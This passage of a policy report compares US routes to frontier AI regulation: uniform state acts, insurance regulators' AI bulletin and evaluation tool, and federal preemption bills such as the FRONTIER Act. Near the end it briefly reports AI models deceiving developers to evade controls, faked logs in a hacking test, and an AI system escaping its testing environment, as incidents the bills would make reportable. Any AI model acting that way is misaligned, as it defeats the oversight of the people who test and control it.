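Some states went further and passed laws to keep UCITA out. A software company anywhere could write into its license that Virginia law applied, which would bring UCITA into a sale with no connection to Virginia. The blocking laws, known as "bomb shelters", void such clauses. WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* describes identically worded statutes in Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia, so UCITA's opponents were also using uniform text. Vermont followed in 2003, and Insurance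 Journal's *Alliance Hails Enactment of VT Electronic Commerce Bill* (2003) reported that an insurance trade group approved. FindLaw also lists Idaho.

The same commission approved both acts in the same year, so procedure cannot explain the difference. UETA removed an obstacle for nearly everyone and did not change the terms of their contracts. UCITA determined who would win disputes between software sellers and their customers, and the two sides still disagreed after years of open meetings. The commission's vote by state is supposed to show that an act has broad support, but it did not predict what legislatures would do. A uniform version of SB 53's disclosure rules might pass as easily as UETA. One that revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would probably meet the kind of opposition that stopped UCITA.

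### The commission's work on AI

The commission had no project on frontier AI safety as of its July 2026 annual meeting. Its main work on AI is a study committee on how state governments use the technology, which it announced in September 2023. The committee's instructions, as reproduced by CDIA, a trade group for companies that handle consumer data, cover how agencies buy AI tools, how to audit the tools and avoid bias, and how people can appeal decisions. A memo to the committee, the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024), collects state and federal rules on those subjects and does not discuss what developers must do before they release a model.

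In April 2026, more than two and a half years after its announcement, the committee was still on the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* list, and no drafting committee had followed. Another study committee is looking at the privacy of brain data, partly because of advances in AI. In May 2026, the list of drafting committees included one on sexual deepfakes, marked inactive. The projects the commission authorized in February 2026 cover topics such as fraudulent property deeds, pet custody after divorce and whether shops must accept cash.

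The commission approved four acts at its July meeting, on trusts and estates, Native American child welfare, occupational licenses for military families, and gifts to minors. It debated three more, none about AI safety, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The commission's president is a partner at that law firm.

The American Law Institute has gone further in one respect by preparing its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's advisers met in June 2026. Courts may eventually use the principles to decide who pays for harm that AI causes, but the principles are not a statute for legislatures to enact.

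### Whether the process suits frontier AI

If the commission appointed a study committee on frontier safety in January 2027 and kept to its usual minimum schedule, it would finish drafting in early 2030 and could take a final vote that July. The first states might enact the uniform act in 2031. By comparison, New York and Illinois both enacted versions of SB 53 within ten months of its signing.

The commission can choose to move faster. It is working with the institute on a project about fraudulent checks and wire transfers, which it has put on what it calls a fast track. But that project revises rules both bodies know well, while a frontier AI committee would start with almost no experience.

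Another obstacle is that the commission generally avoids subjects that are politically controversial or on which many states are unlikely to enact a uniform law. Kobayashi and Ribstein add that it seldom acts until the direction of state law is clear, by which time its help may no longer be useful. They think the method is especially unsuited to fast-moving technology, because a uniform law stays fixed for years and then changes all at once, if states accept the revision.

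The commission's older acts support them on this point. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025), 52 jurisdictions have adopted its trade secrets act, but nobody has updated the text for 40 years. Each legislature also has to pass any revision separately. The commission's 2000 act on agents for student athletes passed in 42 states, but by 2018, three years after the commission approved a revised version, 12 states had passed it. A compute threshold that took as long to change would soon cover the wrong models.

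Defenders reply that the commission has faced doubts about technology before. In the Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2017/2018* (2018), its then president, Anita Ramasastry, conceded that it was hard to produce timely laws in a rapidly changing world. But she pointed to UETA and to an act that gives executors access to a dead person's online accounts. The current version of the accounts act, approved in 2015, was enacted 42 times within three years. She argued that open drafting that includes new groups produces excellent results.

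That record shows that the commission can work quickly and well when it is fitting a new technology into settled law. People already agreed that signatures should be binding and that executors should collect a dead person's property. The commission's attempts to regulate technology companies have gone less smoothly. In 2021 it adopted an act on personal data that, according to the Georgetown Law Technology Review, put businesses ahead of consumers. More than a year later, legislators had introduced it in only three states. The commission had also approved an act in 2019 that would require the company behind a self-driving system to register as the vehicle's legal driver. In February 2020, supporters withdrew a motion for the American Bar Association to endorse that act.

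A narrower act would suit what the commission does well. The act could supply common definitions, one form for incident reports, and rules for sharing confidential reports between states, while letting each legislature decide how strict to be. It could also leave technical details to a body that can revise them without new legislation. The commission did something like this in 2019, when it amended the athlete agents act so that states would not need a new law each time the national college sports association changed its rules. For AI, the hard part would be choosing a body that both developers and their critics trusted to set the technical details.

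Timing would matter even for a modest act. Kobayashi and Ribstein warn that when states' laws have already become similar on their own, a uniform act that only some states adopt can make the law less uniform. If the commission offered its own definition of a frontier model in 2030, some states might switch to it while others kept California's, and developers would have to comply with both.

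## Insurance regulators' model laws and their AI bulletin

The Uniform Law Commission can do nothing to a state that ignores its acts. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) also writes texts for the states to adopt, but it can penalize states that refuse some of them. Insurance is therefore a good test of whether central drafting works better when states are pressured to adopt the texts.

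The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a private nonprofit founded in 1871. Its members are the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. Congress left most insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so an insurer that sells policies in forty states has forty regulators. Much of the NAIC's work is keeping state requirements compatible.

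Before regulators begin a model law, NAIC rules require them to show that the subject needs a national minimum standard or uniform rules, and that members will put real effort into getting it passed. A working group of regulators then writes a draft, and insurers and consumer representatives comment on it. The draft goes to a parent committee and then to the full membership, where it needs a two-thirds vote. State legislatures must still enact it. The officials who vote on an NAIC model will have to enforce it in their own states, which is rarely true of the lawyers who vote on a uniform act. That should keep out unworkable rules, though it may also favor rules that suit regulators.

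### How accreditation works

An insurer's home state examines its finances. The other states where it sells policies could each send their own examiners, at the insurer's expense, but they normally rely on the home state's report. Around 1990, after several large insurers had failed and Congress had begun to ask whether the states could regulate insurers adequately, the NAIC created an accreditation program that set conditions for relying on another state's report.

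To be accredited, a state must have certain laws on solvency, meaning an insurer's ability to pay its claims. These laws cover matters such as how much capital an insurer needs and how it values its investments, and many of them must be "substantially similar" to the NAIC's models. Reviewers also check the insurance department's staff and procedures, with a full review every five years. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, a regulator may generally accept another state's examination report only if that state was accredited at the time or an accredited department took part.

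An insurer that sells policies in its home state and thirty others could face as many as thirty more examinations, at its own expense, if its home state lost accreditation. It therefore has a good reason to urge its own legislators to pass the NAIC's model. Companies have mostly lobbied to remove strict clauses from frontier AI bills. Accreditation gives companies a reason to lobby for a rule, although they will already have had a chance to soften it while the NAIC was drafting it.

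The threat of losing accreditation is weaker against a large state. New York lost its accreditation in 1993, after its legislature had not passed laws that the program required, and the state's insurers kept doing business across the country for years. Other regulators were probably reluctant to re-examine so many big companies.

### Model laws with and without pressure

The strongest example of pressure concerns reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of their own losses. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 million in claims, and a reinsurer has promised to cover $40 million of that. If the regulator allows credit for the reinsurance, the insurer needs to hold only $60 million against those claims. For decades, states generally allowed full credit for a foreign reinsurer's promise only if the reinsurer put up collateral for the whole amount, here $40 million, a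 requirement that European reinsurers resented.

In 2017 the United States agreed with the European Union to end the collateral requirement for reinsurers that met certain financial conditions. The agreement gave the Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, until September 1, 2022 to finish deciding which conflicting state laws federal law should displace. The NAIC amended its credit for reinsurance model in June 2019 and made the changes an accreditation standard from September 1, 2022, and every state had passed them by then.

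States were under much less pressure to pass the NAIC's data security model law, adopted in October 2017. It requires insurers to protect customers' data and to tell regulators about breaches. The Treasury suggested that Congress step in if the states had not produced uniform rules within five years, but no deadline followed, and the model is not an accreditation standard. By April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the model's section on reporting breaches, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

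| NAIC text | Approved | Pressure on states | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for reinsurance amendments | June 2019 | Accreditation and a federal preemption deadline | Every state in a little over three years |
| Data security model law | October 2017 | A suggestion that Congress might act | 28 jurisdictions in eight and a half years, for the reporting section |
| AI model bulletin | December 2023 | None beyond the expectations of other regulators | 25 jurisdictions in two years |

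Accreditation and preemption were due to take effect together, so the reinsurance case cannot show which one moved the legislatures. The subjects also differ, since few voters care about reinsurance collateral, while a data security law puts new duties on thousands of local insurance agencies. Still, the gap in adoption between the two model laws is wide enough to suggest that formal pressure matters a good deal.

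Regulators are also trying to make adoption more attractive. The NAIC plans an online portal where an insurer could report a breach on one form that covers every state's variations. Michael Peterson, a Virginia regulator, told the committee that the portal could encourage more states to pass the law, because it would make reporting easier for insurers in those states.

### The AI bulletin

The NAIC adopted principles on AI in 2020, and on December 4, 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Insurers were already using AI to set prices, choose customers, handle claims and look for fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarizes four NAIC surveys from 2021 to 2025, in which the share of insurers using, planning or exploring AI ranged from 58 percent in life insurance to 88 percent in car insurance.

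Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for any AI system that makes or supports decisions about customers. The law firm Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) lists what the program should include. The insurer should name who is responsible for each system, tell customers when it is using AI, and test its systems before use and again later. Its controls should be stricter where a system could do more harm or where people have less say in the final decision. When it buys a system from a vendor, it should check the vendor's work and seek a contractual right to audit it. Regulators may ask to see records of all this.

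A dispute over the word "bias" nearly delayed the bulletin. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, suggested dropping the word because "we don't really have agreement on what it is", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. Iowa abstained in the committee vote. The final text refers instead to "adverse consumer outcomes" that violate existing insurance standards, and it does not formally define bias or harm. Iowa issued its own version of the bulletin eleven months later.

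### How the bulletin spread

The NAIC (2026) lists the date each jurisdiction adopted the bulletin, up to May 1, 2026. The last column of the table below shows a simple model for comparison.

| Period | New adopters | Running total | New adopters in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |
| April–June 2024 | 6 | 13 | 5.3 |
| July–September 2024 | 4 | 17 | 3.7 |
| October–December 2024 | 4 | 21 | 2.6 |
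| January–March 2025 | 3 | 24 | 1.8 |
| April–June 2025 | 0 | 24 | 1.3 |
| July–September 2025 | 0 | 24 | 0.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 1 | 25 | 0.6 |
| January–April 2026 | 0 | 25 | – |

Adoption was fastest at the start, unlike the S-shaped curve that Gray's contact model produces. The comparison model has no contact between states:

A(t+1) − A(t) = a × (L − A(t))

Here A is the number of adopters so far, L is the number that will eventually adopt, and a is the share of the remaining adopters that act each quarter. With L at 25 and a at 0.3, the model roughly matches the real figures. The match is only suggestive, since nobody could have known in 2023 that adoption would stall at 25. But the shape of the adoption curve makes sense if the states took the text from a common source. Every commissioner received the bulletin on the same day, so none had to wait for a neighbor to try it first.

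Unlike many recent state policies, the bulletin also spread to both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states. Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia adopted it in 2024, as did Massachusetts and Vermont. Quarles found that the first 24 adopters made little or no material change to the text.

The 25 adopters are 24 states and the District of Columbia. The NAIC lists four more states separately because they have their own instruments. Texas, California and Colorado issued theirs before the bulletin, and New York followed in July 2024. Colorado's is a binding regulation, which at first required life insurers that use outside consumer data to set up a system for governing the risks. The other 22 states have neither the bulletin nor a listed substitute, and they face no consequences for this.

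### Speed and its price

Alaska adopted the bulletin 59 days after the NAIC did. A statute could hardly have passed so quickly. It needs a sponsor, committee hearings, votes in the legislature and a governor's signature, and some legislatures meet for only part of the year. A commissioner can issue a bulletin alone, and has usually taken part in writing it. Insurers also have less reason to fight a bulletin because it creates no new legal duties.

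For the same reason, the bulletin is weak. Hilton (2026) writes in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, a report for the trade news site InsuranceNewsNet, that the bulletin "carries no authority". If an insurer has no written AI program, the commissioner cannot fine it for ignoring the bulletin. To impose a fine, the commissioner must show that the insurer broke an existing law, such as a ban on unfair discrimination. A later commissioner can also withdraw the bulletin as easily as a predecessor issued it.

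The NAIC regards the reliance on existing law as a strength. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a policy brief by NAIC staff, argues that insurance law already applies whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. The argument is persuasive when an AI system denies a valid claim, because the law already forbids that. It is weaker when nobody can tell whether a system discriminates, because existing law does not specify how much testing an insurer must do to find out.

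### The evaluation tool

Regulators told insurers in the bulletin to keep records, but had no common way to examine them. In 2026 twelve states tried out a shared set of questions in a pilot that began on March 2 and was due to run through September. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026) describes the four parts of the set, which cover how much AI a company uses, how it governs the risks, how its high-risk systems work and what data those systems use.

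Eight of the twelve states had adopted the bulletin. California and Colorado had their own instruments. Florida and Louisiana had neither, although Florida's commissioner chairs the NAIC committee that oversees the work. A state can use the questions without adopting the bulletin because its power to examine insurers comes from older law.

Some states added the tool to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, and each could change or add questions, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Trade groups had heavily criticized the project before the pilot began, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Regulators had tried to reassure insurers by adding wording that the tool was not meant to create new requirements for how companies assess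 their AI risks.

The pilot led to substantial revisions to the tool, now called the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, in which NAIC staff summarize the changes. Regulators now explicitly ask for an inventory of a company's models, a request that earlier drafts only implied. The revisions also add questions about how the company explains its models' results and oversees models from outside suppliers, and they define agentic AI as systems that can take actions on their own. A regulator can set the threshold above which a model is important enough to report, or let the company choose and disclose one. The second option resembles SB 53's approach to frameworks and has the same weakness, since a company that sets a high threshold will have less to report.

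Written answers may still reveal little about what companies do. At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, said that two companies with the same policy could govern AI very differently in practice. The most consistent answer he heard about governance was that a human was "in the loop", and he usually heard this in conversation rather than seeing it in a document. He recommended asking for an example of a person who had challenged a system's result or stopped it. State officials could ask frontier developers for the same kind of evidence.

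The working group planned two rounds of public comment on the supplement in the autumn and a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists for November 14–17 in Dallas. If the commissioners approved it as planned, states can use it in ordinary examinations without new legislation. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating or a law. It will cover only the companies that a regulator decides to examine. Cole and colleagues suggest adding an AI supplement to insurers' annual statements, which would show how each company's use of AI changes over time.

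### The dispute over a model law

A model law could give the bulletin's expectations legal force, but regulators disagree about whether to write one. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, reports that Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, wanted to start work on one, warning that other state agencies or the federal government would otherwise take over the subject. Ommen thought a model law might be premature, because regulators could use the bulletin and the evaluation tool to learn what insurers were doing before deciding what to require.

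Ommen's argument is reasonable as long as the learning has an end date. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that the case for waiting "could be made on any work on AI indefinitely", since the technology keeps changing. He also pointed out that customers lack rights over how insurers use AI to judge their applications and claims. The evaluation tool does not give customers these rights.

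Conway's warning had already come partly true. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a separate group for state lawmakers, had introduced its own model act, which would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim. The act was based on a bill that had failed in Florida, much as New York's first frontier AI bill drew on one that California's governor had vetoed. Insurance trade groups called the act premature and objected to applying one rule to every kind of AI and insurance.

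In December 2025 the NAIC was still considering further rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *Regulatory Update* (2025). The working group's August 2026 report to its parent committee described the evaluation tool but did not mention a model law. Ommen's side had in effect gained more time. A model law would also take far longer to spread than the bulletin did unless the NAIC made it an accreditation standard, which would be hard to justify because the accreditation program is built around solvency.

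### A private body that shapes public law

Critics object that the NAIC, a private organization, in effect makes public law. The objection is strongest where state law requires insurers to follow the latest version of an NAIC manual, such as its accounting rules. When the NAIC changes the manual, insurers' legal duties can change without a vote in any legislature. Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, argued in 2018 that this kind of delegation violates many state constitutions.

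Some consumer advocates also think the NAIC is too close to the companies its members regulate. They called its work on AI "devoid of any guidance" (Hilton, 2025, *Switching Sides*). But Quarles, which advises insurers, calls the NAIC's AI bulletin prescriptive.

The NAIC argues in its defense that its members are elected or appointed public officials and that a model law binds nobody until a legislature passes it. The NAIC also publishes drafts and minutes and takes public comments, although some of its groups meet in sessions open only to regulators. This defense answers much of the criticism of the AI bulletin, which each commissioner chose to issue under powers the legislature had already granted. It is less convincing for accreditation standards, because a legislature that rejects one exposes the state's insurers to extra examinations.

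A frontier AI law that left technical details to an outside body would raise the same problem. Legislators could reduce it by adopting a particular edition of the body's standard and voting on each later edition, but they would lose much of the speed that made delegation attractive.

### What frontier AI regulators could borrow

The shared questions would be the easiest part to copy. Officials in California, New York and Illinois could agree on one list of questions about safety frameworks and each add their own where their laws differ. New York's office could probably require answers by regulation, while California's officials might have to rely on cooperation. A shared portal for incident reports would also help, but it would put sensitive reports in one place. The NAIC had a cybersecurity incident in summer 2026, and the chair of its technology committee then asked for a security review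 of the planned breach-reporting portal.

A bulletin would be harder to copy because it has to come from an official with authority over the companies. Every state has an insurance regulator, but only New York has an office dedicated to frontier developers. Attorneys general are the nearest equivalent elsewhere. They could issue common guidance on how consumer protection law applies to a developer's claims about safety. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on similar laws. Such guidance could spread quickly for the same reasons the insurance bulletin did. But it could not require a developer to test a model or report an accident unless existing law already did.

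Insurance regulators may also reach some AI developers through the insurers that use their products. An NAIC working group has drafted a framework under which suppliers of data and models used to price and underwrite property and casualty insurance would register with regulators. Commenters objected that suppliers would have to vouch for compliance they could not control, and questioned whether registration would really be voluntary if insurers faced limits on using unregistered products. Similar rules for banks or hospitals could put pressure on developers in states with no frontier AI law, but they would address harm to bank customers and hospital patients, not the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon.

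Accreditation would be the hardest part to reproduce. It works in insurance because states save much effort by relying on one another's examinations, whereas a frontier AI developer can now send much the same documents to every state with little extra work. Mutual reliance would be more valuable if several states required expensive audits or tests. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California may add independent testing. Each state could agree to accept the other's results only while the other maintained its standards.

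Even then, most states would face little pressure to adopt the standard. Nearly every state has its own insurers, which would suffer if the state lost accreditation and can lobby the legislature. Most states have no frontier developer, so no local company would lose anything if the legislature refused to adopt the standard. A federal preemption deadline, the other source of pressure in the reinsurance case, would work wherever the companies were based, but the states cannot impose one on themselves.

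## The view that only a national law can give coherence

A federal preemption deadline was part of the reason every state changed its reinsurance rules in time. States cannot set such a deadline for one another, so some people conclude that Congress should replace the state laws on frontier AI with a single federal law.

### The case for one law

Supporters of a national law argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's rule about training affects what users get in all of them. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the White House argued in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security.

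Supporters also point to compliance costs, which matching texts reduce but do not remove. A developer subject to fifty copies of SB 53 would still have fifty agencies to report to, fifty attorneys general who could sue it and fifty legislatures to watch for amendments. President Trump went further in December 2025, writing that a company can't be expected "to get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something" (StateScoop), but none of the three state laws requires approval before a company trains or releases a model. CCIA, the technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). That pause would have covered AI rules of every kind, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of three laws that apply mainly to a handful of developers.

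The national security argument is stronger. A state agency has little access to classified intelligence about who is trying to steal a model, and it cannot control exports. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) adds that the federal government has far more staff and experience for complex regulation than any state, and that the government should start building expertise now because it can't do so in a crisis. The paper's example is Illinois's audits, where the developer pays the auditor. Auditors may therefore compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of careless ones.

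Bullock also thinks federal officials will act on dangerous models whether or not Congress passes a law. In June 2026, they used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and in practice the company had to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic had no established process for contesting the decision.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage, while a federal ceiling is a limit that they may not exceed. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines if that rule were a floor, but would have to stop enforcing them if it were a ceiling.

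People who want a national law for the sake of coherence usually want a ceiling, because only a ceiling guarantees a single rule. A floor would better serve people who mainly fear weak rules. It would impose duties in the 47 states that have no frontier AI law, while leaving every state free to add to them.

A ceiling can also be narrow or broad. Congress could stop states from adding to the federal rules on incident reports while leaving them free to regulate chatbots for children, or it could bar them from regulating AI models at all.

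### The case against a ceiling

Opponents of preemption argue that states can try out rules that Congress may later adopt. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Brookings, another think tank, describes California as the test bed for frontier AI rules. So far, state experiments have produced few results. No state has tested a ban on releasing dangerous models, and only California's law is in force. The Illinois audits may be the most informative experiment, but a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 could end them before they begin.

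A second worry is that a ceiling would keep a weak standard in place. If one state's law is too weak, other states can pass stronger ones, but under a ceiling they would have to wait for Congress. Bullock supports federal regulation but thinks broad preemption could lock in a 2026 framework just as more capable models make it inadequate, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

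The third concerns timing. If a federal law cancels state duties on the day the president signs it but gives an agency a year to put new ones in place, neither set binds developers in the meantime.

### From the moratorium to a federal draft

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have replaced state laws with almost nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI, while sparing laws that made AI easier to build or use. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that its backers had cut it from ten years to five before the vote.

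In November 2025 President Trump urged Congress to try again to preempt state AI laws, and supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. The sponsors of later bills seem to have reached the same conclusion.

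Trump then issued an executive order. StateScoop describes an earlier draft that would have created a task force to challenge state AI laws and restricted funding to states that enforced them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to ask a court to strike the law down and direct agencies to withhold money where Congress has given them that choice. The order therefore made state AI laws riskier to pass.

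On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations and asked Congress to enact them by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. It wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard but would have let states keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection, laws that protect children, and control over how their own agencies use AI.

By June, Anthropic's Mythos model had made security risks harder to dismiss. On June 2, OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on "reverse federalism", its term for having Congress codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favored more oversight of AI, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal safety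 duties in exchange for limits on state law.

### The Great American AI Act

The draft would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment and later ones every six months. Unlike the Illinois auditor, this one would have to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its own framework. But Bullock points out that the draft is unclear about what would happen if the precautions were inadequate. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might be able to ignore the auditor's advice.

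In return, states could not, for three years, enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that this time limit would force Congress to revisit the subject. Only the preemption would expire, so the federal duties would stay in force and states could then add stricter ones, unless Congress extended the ban.

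The sponsors and their critics disagreed about which laws the ban would cover. Trahan's office listed California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks for AI-generated content, as well as the three frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

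The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, labor and civil society groups. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed its preemption.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and the ban on state rules would cover only catastrophic-risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, backed the revised bill, according to *ICYMI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

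### What the federal bills took from the states

Bullock says some of the June draft's transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The table compares the three state laws with the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the June draft and with the July bill.

| Provision | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same, though officials could raise it |
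| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable in some cases | Left out | Restored in similar words |
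| Outside audit | Illinois only: yearly from 2028 | Every six months, including whether precautions are adequate | Yearly compliance audit; the largest developers also need ongoing assessments of adequacy |

The June draft also copied California's deadlines for incident reports instead of the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois. It left out the ownership filings those two states require.

The draft also used text from several earlier federal bills, according to DLA Piper (2026), including one that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute. Its plan for licensing auditors resembled early versions of a Virginia bill that the legislature cut down to a study before passing it. Like the Illinois audit, the federal audit may be based partly on text that no state had enacted.

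Both federal texts correct at least one weakness that New York and Illinois had copied, by making the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody is hurt. The revised bill also covers a start-up that has spent $1 billion on development but earned only $60 million over three years. SB 53's revenue test would exempt such a company from the framework duty.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", nearly the same exception that left room for argument about the faked logs in OpenAI's hacking test. But it also makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is injured, so a similar attack would probably have to be reported on that ground. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment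 that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The July bill goes well beyond the state laws by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Developers could demand a hearing and appeal in court. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, which would prevent them from improvising as they did with Fable.

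So copying from the states did not limit Congress's drafters to the mildest rule. But these are only bills, and many strict provisions were dropped from state bills before a final vote.

Research on earlier policies gives little help in predicting whether a federal law will follow. Connor and Clauset found no typical number of state adoptions after which a policy becomes national, so three adoptions neither rule out a federal law nor suggest that one is imminent. They didn't examine whether policies were weaker or stronger by the time they became national.

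### How the July bill answers the objections

The revised bill narrows its preemption of state law but addresses the other two objections less fully. It would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better training methods made a model dangerous with only 5 × 10^25 operations, officials could not extend the law to it by regulation. States might not be able to cover it either, in which case Congress would have to amend the law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no end date for the preemption.

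The summary is also unclear about existing state laws. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which might not affect SB 53, but then names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the ban targets. AVERI, an AI auditing research group, welcomed the bill but wanted to ensure that states would not lose their laws before the federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

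Suppose the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027. The under secretary would have until August 28 to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish one and arrange their first compliance audit. If the state laws stopped applying on the day of signing, no law would require a large developer to publish or follow a framework for up to a year. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent began.

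Federal officials might also enforce the law weakly. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive audit reports and sue for violations, so a state barred from writing its own rule could still enforce the federal one. But the US attorney general could intervene in a state's case over the largest developers' assessments, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

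Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's remaining preemption of state law and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. State whistleblower protections might survive, since the summary does not list them among the subjects states would be barred from regulating.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

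Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block releases would resemble the rule Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

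Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take over in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so someone would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

A Democratic majority will probably ask for stricter duties or less preemption than the June draft offered. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". But Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A federal floor would give the president little of what he has asked for, so a deal would probably still have to combine stronger federal duties with some limit on the states.

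### State clauses that make room for a federal rule

California and New York already have provisions that let developers follow federal rules in place of some state ones, without preemption. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that notifies the office can then meet California's reporting duty by following the federal text, even if that means reporting only to the federal government. If it breaks the federal requirements, it also violates SB 53.

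Because federal guidance can qualify for designation, California could give legal force to a standard that is voluntary at the national level. State officials also decide whether the federal text is good enough, and they can withdraw the designation if the text is weakened. Under preemption, Congress would decide whether the federal standard is good enough.

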